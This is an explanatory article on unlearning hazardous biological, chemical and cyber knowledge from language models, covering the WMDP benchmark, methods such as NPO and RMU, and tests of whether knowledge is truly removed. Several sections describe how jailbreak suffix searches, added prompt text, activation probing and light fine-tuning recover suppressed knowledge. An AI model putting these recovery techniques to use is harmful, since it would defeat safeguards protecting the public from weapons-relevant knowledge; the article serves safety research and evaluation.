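# Unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models, and the problem of relearning

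## What has to be removed, and who might bring it back

Unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers first developed it for privacy, and now also study it as a safeguard against the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, including some about pathogens, toxic chemicals and ways of breaking into computers. A model stores what it learns in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training. A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge from users can train the finished model to refuse questions about it, or can try to remove it from the model.

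Developers usually deal with hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, until it refuses certain requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves the facts in its weights as latent knowledge, which it does not show in its ordinary answers. A jailbreak, an input crafted to get round the refusal, can bring this knowledge out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, asked the language model Yi-34B one question on biosecurity and one on cybersecurity, and it refused both. They then ran a program that searched for strings of text to add to the questions, and the model answered in fewer than 50 rounds of search. Two questions are too few to measure how often this works, but the answers can only have come from the weights. The main argument for unlearning is that a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the model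 does not have.

Refusal is a form of suppression, which keeps knowledge out of a model's answers but leaves it in the weights, while removal takes it out of the weights. Some researchers openly choose suppression. The method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker that the provider's software can insert but a user cannot. Its designers acknowledge that someone might circumvent the marker, since all the knowledge is still there. Other methods are called unlearning but still only suppress knowledge, so the field needs a definition of removal that does not depend on the model's answers.

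Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, supply one. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ stand for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if and only if

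$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Put less formally: if the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned from texts with that date in them, its weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way from the weights it has now. No method of inspection, however clever, could then recover the year. The definition is strict, and it covers only facts that cannot be worked out from other facts. Much dangerous knowledge is not like that.

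### A model that never learned

In practice, a developer uses one collection of text, the forget set, to represent what the model should lose and another, the retain set, to represent what it should keep. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical formulation, in which the forget set $D_f$ is part of the training data $D$ and the retain set is the rest, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. The ideal standard is a model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained ones, so agreement on a list of test questions is not enough to establish it.

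This standard fits the problem researchers devised it for, which was removing personal data from trained models. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still disputed. Destroying a whole model because one person among thousands asked for deletion would be excessive, and retraining it after every request would be prohibitively expensive. Unlearning was meant to achieve the same result with much less computation. In such a case the forget set is at least well defined, since it consists of that person's records. For this reason, Barez,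 Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, judge privacy to be the most viable use of unlearning.

Removing dangerous capabilities is a later and harder application of unlearning. Earlier methods mostly erased particular samples or facts, as Li and colleagues point out. A developer worried about biological weapons, however, wants to remove a whole area of a science. Retraining, the ideal standard, discards all the computation that went into the existing model, and few developers could justify that expense for today's largest models. As a result, there is seldom a retrained model to compare an unlearned one against.

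Choosing which texts to leave out would be hard even with unlimited money. Xu and colleagues observe that a capability may derive from records nobody has identified, and a forget set that is easy to assemble can miss some of them. A few items are easy to pick, such as a file with the structure of a dangerous virus. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that knows no school chemistry. They also cite the image generator CommonCanvas, which was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce something close to Mickey Mouse, because people had published their own snapshots of the character under such licences. Barez and colleagues expect the same of language models, which may rebuild a lost capability by recombining harmless knowledge they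 kept. This problem is greatest for knowledge that follows from general principles. It is smaller for details that someone had to discover by experiment, which include much practical laboratory knowledge.

Researchers have taken opposite approaches to specifying what a model should forget. Li and colleagues collect a sample of texts from a hazardous field as the forget set and look for a method that generalises from them to the rest of the field. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) drops the forget set and specifies only what the model should retain, on the ground that no one can list every harmful expression in advance. Forgetting everything else would suit a model with a narrow job better than a general assistant, which is useful because it can do things nobody thought to list.

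### Three kinds of access

Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after further training that is too limited, or too unrelated, to have taught it from scratch. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, fine-tuning on some of the supposedly removed facts restored accuracy on others to at least 88 per cent of the original model's level. Whether someone can do this to a given model depends on what access they have to it.

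Most people can only send questions to a provider's service and read the answers. The provider can filter the traffic, see who is asking, and change or withdraw the model at any time. For these users, an unlearning method has to withstand rephrased questions and jailbreak attempts. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, judge that suppression is enough against casual attempts but fails against someone who searches systematically for an input that works. No change to the weights can prevent a user who already has part of the missing information from pasting it into the question, and the model can then reason with it as it could have before unlearning.

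Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy on them, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. Fine-tuning can strip away refusals and reawaken suppressed knowledge, so this customer is more dangerous than one who only asks questions. But the provider can run the unlearning procedure on the customised copy just before putting it into service, and Li and colleagues leave fine-tuning after unlearning outside their threat model for that reason. The unlearning then doesn't have to survive further training, but it must take little enough compute to repeat for every customer and be precise enough to preserve what the customer's fine-tuning added.

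An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Anyone who has a model's weights, including a thief who copied them from a closed model, can discard the provider's filters, examine the model's internal activity, alter the weights directly and fine-tune as often as they like, and nobody will repair the damage afterwards. The only protection is to remove the hazardous knowledge from the model itself. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the resulting model would have to be equivalent to one trained without the forget set, and that none of the methods they review achieves this.

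Even that level has a limit, since someone with enough text on the subject can teach it to a model that never saw it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) expect that much more data or computing power would partially recover the knowledge even in models trained with data filtering, which leaves hazardous texts out of training. At most, a developer can aim to make restoring the knowledge about as hard as teaching it the first time. That would still be valuable. A person who already has a complete set of hazardous texts gains little from a model that can recite them, so the more worrying attacker has a fraction of the material and gets the rest out of the weights.

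Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not solve this case. They write that malicious actors can "trivially" reintroduce unlearned information into models with downloadable weights, and that the risk will remain if open models catch up with closed ones. By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

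### The full model for vetted users

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model also withholds it from people who need it. Defenders of computer networks study the same techniques as attackers, and vaccine researchers need virology. Li and colleagues therefore propose that a provider keep two versions. The public would get the unlearned model, while approved users such as security professionals, virologists and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) would get the original, also through the provider's service. This makes much less selective removal tolerable, because the side effects would no longer affect these specialists.

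It also moves part of the burden from the model to an identity check. Li and colleagues compare this with the "know your customer" rules in finance, because the provider has to verify who its customers are and what they intend. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes what that might involve for cybersecurity firms. A firm applies and may have to name the staff who would use the model. The developer or a third party checks the firm's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of particular employees. Those who pass then log in with hardware security keys. For biology, *BioTIER* (2026) reports that verification by institutional affiliation exists in neighbouring domains, but that no one has deployed it systematically for AI biosecurity. Users may share or fake credentials, and a genuine affiliation proves who they are but not what they intend.

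Newer designs keep this idea but need only one model. Roland and colleagues add small modules to a network before training and steer most of what it learns about each sensitive domain, such as virology or cybersecurity, into that domain's module. The provider switches modules on or off for each class of user. Training separate models on filtered data for five such classes would cost five times as much. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) relocates hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks with only a few active at a time. Removing the chosen sub-networks lowered scores on WMDP, Li and colleagues' test of hazardous knowledge, by between 9.5 and 48.4 percentage points, while the median change on general tests was 0.6 points. The paper calls this "separation rather than destruction". The full version still contains everything, so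 safety depends on vetting users and keeping the full weights secret.

### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

To test whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, researchers need questions about that knowledge, but publishing the most dangerous questions and their answers would itself be a hazard. Companies had kept their own tests private, so outside researchers had nothing to measure against. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to get around this problem. It cost more than $200,000 to develop and consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

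Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to pass through. For biology these run from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release, and for a cyberattack from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it afterwards. The experts then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage, and wrote questions that stop short of the most sensitive answers. Some questions concern a precursor of hazardous knowledge, meaning research that comes before the dangerous step. Others concern a neighbour, meaning a topic close to hazardous knowledge in a field where the degree of hazard varies widely, or a component, such as one working part of a cyberweapon. The experts favoured knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, so that a model could lose it and still be useful to defenders. At least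 two experts from different organisations checked every question.

The team then screened the questions, immediately dropping any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls.

The value of the test depends on whether these safer questions are a good proxy for the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues could check this because their screening had set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. They gave the public and the withheld questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after applying their unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Accuracy on the two sets was close both times. This is good evidence that when a model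 loses the public knowledge, it also loses more sensitive knowledge of the same type. However, the check covered only one model, one method and one of the three fields, and the withheld questions were written through the same process as the public ones.

A high score shows that a model can pick out the right facts. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 82 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25. A model that scores this well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Many of the biology questions also draw on open-access papers that were probably in the training data, so a model may do well by remembering them without understanding them.

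Li and colleagues reason that an unaltered model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, though they warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety. A low score is harder to interpret after unlearning. A model that has lost the facts will choose among the four options at random, and so will a model that still holds them but can no longer use them to answer. A low score therefore can't distinguish removal from suppression, although a high score does show that the procedure failed.

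## Carrying out the removal

The best-known unlearning methods all fine-tune a model that has already been trained. Some train it to continue text from the forget set as a model that had never read it would, some train it to predict that text badly, and others train it to turn its internal representation of the text into noise partway through the network. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

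### Continuing the text as a stranger would

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B, an open-weight chat model made by Meta. They explain that penalising the model each time it correctly predicts the next word of the novels works badly. Most words in a novel follow from ordinary English rather than the plot, so when Harry introduces himself, penalising "Harry" after "my name is" mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". The penalty also works badly on words that do depend on the plot, because a model pushed away from naming Ron as Harry's best friend simply switches to Hermione.

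What they needed was the word that a model ignorant of the books would predict. They had no such model, but they could easily make its opposite by training Llama further on the books. This "reinforced" model drifts towards Harry Potter even when the prompt barely hints at it, so the tokens whose logits rise between the original and the reinforced model are the ones specific to the books. The formula pushes those tokens down:

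$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, $\alpha$ is a positive constant (5 in the paper), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If reinforcement raises a token's logit from 10 to 12, its new logit is $10 - 5 \times 2 = 0$. A token whose logit falls keeps its original value.

The comparison fails when the original model is already almost certain of the answer, because further training can then barely raise that answer's probability. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest an ordinary replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the translated text, used its logits as the baseline in the formula, and took the highest-scoring token at each position as the new target. They then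 fine-tuned the model on the untranslated text with these targets, so that it learned to continue a passage about Harry and Hermione as if it had not been trained on the books. Translation could introduce inconsistencies, such as Harry saying his name is Jon. To limit this, they left a name's later appearances in a passage out of the training signal.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama's original training. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and none of its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 0.026. Using the dictionary of replacements without the reinforced model could achieve the same familiarity score, but it lowered the benchmark scores more. The model still showed a few traces of the books, such as listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools.

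Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would carry over to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more ideas. This is a serious limitation for removing hazardous knowledge. A story still makes sense when Quidditch is replaced with Skyball, but it is hard to see what could replace a step in a laboratory procedure and still leave a sensible text to take new targets from.

### Raising the loss

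Other researchers kept the simpler idea of penalising correct predictions. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the text $x$. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set $D_f$, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

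Running training backwards on the forget set, to undo what the model learned from it, quickly makes the model's general abilities collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the procedure can always improve its score by making the forget set less likely. In a simple classifier that the paper analyses, the updates also stay about the same size after the model has stopped giving the right answer, and the weights keep moving away from their starting point at a steady rate.

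A method can badly damage a model in this way before it has removed much hazardous knowledge. In Li and colleagues' experiments, LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology only from 63.7 to 59.5 per cent, while the model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Many methods add ordinary training on the retain set, which helps offset the damage, but the forget loss can still decrease without limit.

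Negative preference optimization (NPO) supplies one. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse answers, which here are the texts of the forget set. For each such text, let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log(1 + r^\beta)],$$

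where $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the probability of a forget text approaches zero, so does the loss, and there is nothing more to gain. Each text's update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, once the model gives a text a hundredth of its original probability, $w$ is about 0.02 and the text has almost no further effect. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

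Zhang and colleagues proved that negative preference optimization (NPO) moves a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. They also tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

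Biology is harder to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than invented authors are, and NPO's slower collapse can evidently still do a lot of damage. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied NPO and RMU to Llama-3-8B. NPO reduced WMDP accuracy to 28 per cent and RMU reduced it to 27. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, the NPO model scored 46 per cent and the RMU model 60. NPO had lowered the logits of all four answer letters together, and when the NPO model wrote freely about WMDP topics, its most likely tokens were fragments of malformed text.

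### Scrambling the activations

RMU leaves the model's predictions alone and works on its activations, the lists of numbers into which each layer of the network turns every token before handing them to the next layer. The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the original model and updates a second copy. It begins by drawing a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which stays fixed for the whole run. When the updated copy reads a hazardous text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens, the forget loss measures how far its activations $M_{\text{updated}}$ at one chosen layer lie from $\mathbf{u}$ scaled by a constant $c$:

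$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right].$$

Both copies then read a harmless text $x_r$, and the retain loss measures how far apart their activations are:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

The procedure reduces $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$ by adjusting weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. A larger $\alpha$ better protects general ability. The procedure alternates between biology and cybersecurity texts to remove hazardous knowledge of both subjects.

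An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction made no difference, and that the method worked by making the activations too large for the later layers to process.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens in those later layers in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. Suppose that RMU works as intended, so that every token of a hazardous text leaves the chosen layer as $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a small random error. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for two quite different questions, and have almost no information from which to work out an answer. On this assumption, the logits for the next token follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on $c\,\mathbf{u}$ and not on the question. The authors predicted that the model would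 lose confidence in its tokens and produce wrong or meaningless answers. They tested this by having Zephyr-7B answer 3,260 WMDP questions and recording the highest logit for each token it generated. After RMU, these values clustered lower than in the original model.

This mechanism can work without removing the facts from the weights. The layers after the chosen one are unchanged, and they fail because of the activations they receive. Li and colleagues themselves write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", which would make it suppression in the terms used here.

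### What RMU took away

Zephyr-7B answered 63.7 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly before RMU and 31.2 per cent afterwards. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so its score above chance fell from 38.7 points to 6.2, a loss of about 84 per cent. Its MMLU score fell by one point. The larger models Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B gave similar results. The table shows all scores before and after RMU as percentages.

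| Model | WMDP biology | Share of above-chance biology score lost | WMDP cyber-security | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 84% | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 89% | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 82% | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

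The last two columns show the main side effect. MMLU's virology and computer security questions test introductory knowledge that nobody had meant to remove. Zephyr-7B lost about 97 per cent of its above-chance score in virology, a larger share than it lost on the hazardous biology itself. This barely affects the overall MMLU score because virology is one of 57 subjects. Slightly less related subjects lost much less: college biology fell from 68.1 to 63.2 per cent on the same model, and college computer science from 50 to 49.

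The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP chemistry questions stayed at 45.8 per cent, so the unlearning did not affect every hazardous subject.

### Layer and strength

These results depend on which layer RMU acts on and how strongly, which is controlled by $c$. Li and colleagues tuned these settings separately for each model and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral, and layer 15 for Yi-34B. The best value of $c$ was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two.

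Dang and colleagues held $c$ at 6.5 on Zephyr-7B and varied the layer that RMU targets. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, the activations for hazardous text start out smaller than $c$ and grow towards it during training. In the later layers they are already larger than $c$ and hardly change, so the forget loss never converges. Raising $c$ lowers WMDP accuracy faster but also lowers MMLU accuracy more.

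Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed $c$ with a multiple of the size of each text's activations in the original model. This made unlearning effective at most layers. At layer 7, it reduced Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology to 23.7 per cent, compared with 28.8 in their own run of ordinary RMU, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0 compared with 56.8.

### Texts for the forget set

RMU does not train the model on the WMDP questions. Its forget set for biology consists of the research papers that the experts used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues built the set by searching GitHub by keyword and keeping the passages that a language model rated as most clearly about attack techniques.

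The cybersecurity texts match the test poorly. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched the forget set for words of seven or more letters from each correct answer. They found at least one for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but for only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. Even the lower figure overstates the overlap, because four of the five cybersecurity matches they read closely were coincidences, such as "address" in a text about network hardware and a question about computer memory. They estimate that the texts teach 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity answers. Five cases are few for such an estimate, and the search could have missed short answers that the texts do contain, but the mismatch is too large to be explained by these limitations.

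If the forget set contains only a small part of the answers, RMU cannot have brought the score on the whole test down to near chance by erasing what was in those texts. It must be disrupting the model's handling of the subject as a whole. SHRED, which targets the content of the texts, lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points, and Hu and colleagues treat WMDP as outside the method's intended scope. A developer who wants to remove a whole field may need broad disruption like RMU's, but it makes the losses in neighbouring subjects unsurprising.

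Some of the test questions should also survive a precise removal. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions not to be dangerous. If Gemma 2 9B, which started at 58 per cent, kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

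A lower score would mean the method had removed harmless knowledge too. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B gives 28 per cent, almost exactly the model's score after RMU. But given what happened to the model's computer security score, RMU is unlikely to have reached that score by preserving the model's ability to answer the harmless questions.

A forget set can instead follow the test closely. *RepSelect* (2026) took 189 WMDP biology questions with short answers and used a language model to write 20 simple sentences stating each fact. Using three sentences per fact worked better than using more, probably because the first ones were of higher quality. These sentences specify what to remove much more precisely than research papers do. But a low test score then shows only that the method works on facts someone has already listed.

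### Texts for the retain set

The retain set matters as much as the forget set, because it limits what the method removes. Li and colleagues had assembled general biology papers and ordinary computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles on unrelated topics. Texts close to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. The drawback of using unrelated articles was that nothing in training protected the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

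Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that the retain set in effect defines what a model forgets. The model has to forget a limited list of facts, however it is asked about them, and retain everything else it knows. They built training and test questions around four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. The forget questions ask for a fact directly (how many seconds after launch did the shuttle break apart?), in reverse (which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?) or indirectly, without naming the shuttle. The retain questions range from Challenger's earlier flights to unrelated disasters, and include some that share only a word or sentence pattern with the forget set.

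Better training texts have improved NPO and GradDiff more than many changes of algorithm have. After NPO training on a cruder set, made only of direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model revealed 16 per cent of the facts when asked directly, but 96 per cent in response to at least one kind of question. Training on the fuller set cut this to 12 per cent. For GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the fuller set nearly doubled accuracy on the retain questions, from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent. The original model scored 51.1 per cent.

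RMU was the exception, because with either training set each fact still came out under some form of question. With the cruder set, the model reacted to the word "Challenger" with a capital letter, whatever the subject, but not to "challenger" in lower case. Twenty-five facts about one accident are much narrower than the broad fields for which Li and colleagues designed RMU, so this failure may not carry over to WMDP. Still, a method that responds to vocabulary would probably damage knowledge of introductory virology, which shares much of its vocabulary with hazardous virology.

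SHRED doesn't use a separate retain set. Like *Who's Harry Potter?*, it relies on the observation that most tokens in a text have little to do with the knowledge the text contains. It first runs the original model on each forget text and marks the tokens that were hardest to predict, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms. Training then lowers the probability of those tokens and keeps the model's predictions close to the original everywhere else, so the ordinary language in the forget text serves as the retain set. This protects grammar and common phrases, but it doesn't directly protect related facts that the forget texts don't mention.

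### What the model writes instead

A model still responds to questions about material it has unlearned. After the unlearning in *Who's Harry Potter?*, Llama gave the fluent but false answer that Harry Potter is a British actor, writer and director. Models unlearned with RMU or NPO often produce meaningless text. Li and colleagues took gibberish in response to an attempted jailbreak as a good sign because it gave the attacker nothing useful, but the same output is also useless to a student with an ordinary virology question.

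Peleg and colleagues measured how often this happens. After a Llama model had unlearned their four topics one after another, 84.1 per cent of its answers to forget questions were gibberish with GradDiff and 25.3 per cent with NPO. Some of the readable answers contained harmful made-up claims about real people. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, trains the model to say that it cannot verify the information, even when part of the original answer is already in the text. With this method, the model produced no gibberish and revealed 3 per cent of the facts, while its accuracy on the retain questions fell only from 53.2 to 51.6 per cent. Accuracy on the facts closest to the forgotten ones fell further, from 44.0 to 38.7 per cent. A polite refusal is much more acceptable than gibberish, but developers were already training models to refuse before they turned to unlearning.

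## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model that scores near chance on WMDP may still have the hazardous knowledge, so researchers try to recover it. They ask for it in other ways, look for it in the model's internal activity, and train the model further to see what returns.

### Asking in other ways

The model from *Who's Harry Potter?*, which was trained to continue the novels as a model unfamiliar with them would, was one of the first to go through such tests. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) started with the familiarity measure its makers had used, on which the unlearned model scored 77 per cent lower than the original Llama. The unlearned model still scored lower when the prompts were in Spanish and Russian. It also showed less familiarity than the original Llama with a prompt telling it to act as if it did not know the books.

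But a high familiarity score requires names and terms from the novels, which the unlearning had trained the model to avoid. Lynch and colleagues therefore tried trivia questions. When each question offered two possible answers, most of the gap between the unlearned model and the original disappeared, and on short-answer questions the unlearned model did better. Much of the knowledge that the unlearning targeted was still there. The unlearned model had also become less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

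Hazardous knowledge can survive in the same way. Researchers usually score WMDP by checking which letter, A to D, a model chooses. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers instead compared the probabilities that 23 unlearned models assigned to the full text of each answer to the cybersecurity questions. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, 14 of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

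Direct questions can also make very different methods look alike. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) asked Llama-3-8B the WMDP biology questions, first directly and then with several kinds of added text meant to draw out the answers, and recorded the highest score. The original model answered 69.1 per cent correctly. RMU reduced this to 25.0 per cent and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, to 26.1. With the added text, the RMU model scored 28.1 per cent and the SimNPO model 60.1.

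*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reports a similar gap on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Prompts designed to extract the forgotten biographies succeeded in 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of attempts, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 per cent on a model with no unlearning. An attempt counts as a success if another language model gives the answer a leakage score above 0.2, a threshold low enough that some guesses may pass, so these percentages are not shares of facts recovered. The study also covers only one model, with 3 billion parameters.

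何 (2026) reports in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* that only 33 of 1,116 attempts succeeded in seven languages other than English. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because a small model that learned about the authors in English may do badly in other languages anyway. Lynch and colleagues had the same problem, because the original Llama's familiarity also dropped sharply in Spanish and Russian.

### Looking inside the model

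A model might work out an answer internally and still not give it. To check for this, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. On easy trivia questions, Lynch and colleagues' probes did as well on the unlearned Harry Potter model as on the original. *Suppression is not Deletion* describes a similar result for models that write code. After these models had unlearned outdated features of programming libraries, probes could still tell the outdated features from the current ones.

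RMU passed a test of this type. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, converted the activations at each layer of Zephyr-7B directly into scores for the four answer letters. At the best layer, accuracy on WMDP biology questions was 66.2 per cent for the original model, 38.6 per cent after NPO and 31.8 per cent after RMU.

This is expected from a method that scrambles activations early in the network. Activations show only what the model computed for a particular question, and the weights may hold facts that the scrambled activations don't reflect. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), and later Łucki and colleagues, recovered many of the answers RMU had suppressed by manipulating prompts or internal activity without changing any weights, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

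### Training the model further

Deeb and Roger test whether facts remain in a model's weights without having to locate them. They choose a set of facts so that knowing some does not help in guessing the others, such as the exact years of unrelated events. After applying unlearning to the whole set, they split it into two groups, fine-tune the model on the first, and ask it about the second.

The fine-tuning trains the model to answer this type of question again, but contains no information about the second group. If unlearning had removed those facts, accuracy on them would stay low. If accuracy rises, the answers must have come from the weights, so unlearning had only suppressed them. This inference holds only if the facts are independent, because a model can rebuild a missing subject from a few pieces. Independence is easier to defend for dates than for questions from a single field of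 biology.

Deeb and Roger tried this on gradient ascent, RMU and training on false versions of the facts. The 88 per cent they report is a share of the original model's accuracy, not of the accuracy lost in unlearning. A model that originally answered 64 per cent of four-option questions correctly would keep about 39 per cent of that accuracy just by guessing.

One dataset gave the opposite result. It consisted of invented names and birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. An early version contained duplicate names with different birthdays. After correcting this, the researchers could not recover the unlearned birthdays, so unlearning seems to have worked. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that facts a model learns in late fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from its original training. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which first teach a model facts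 about invented authors, make unlearning look more effective than it would be on hazardous knowledge.

Someone trying to restore hazardous knowledge may not have any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore fine-tuned unlearned models only on general information from public articles on subjects related to 15 WMDP questions. They made sure that none of this text directly answered a test question, then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. A language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade for a model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning. The grades partly reflect how relevant a reply is to the question, so some of the gain may come from the model writing sensibly again. With RMU, further training easily restored the ability to answer multiple-choice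 questions, but not the ability to complete sentences on the subject.

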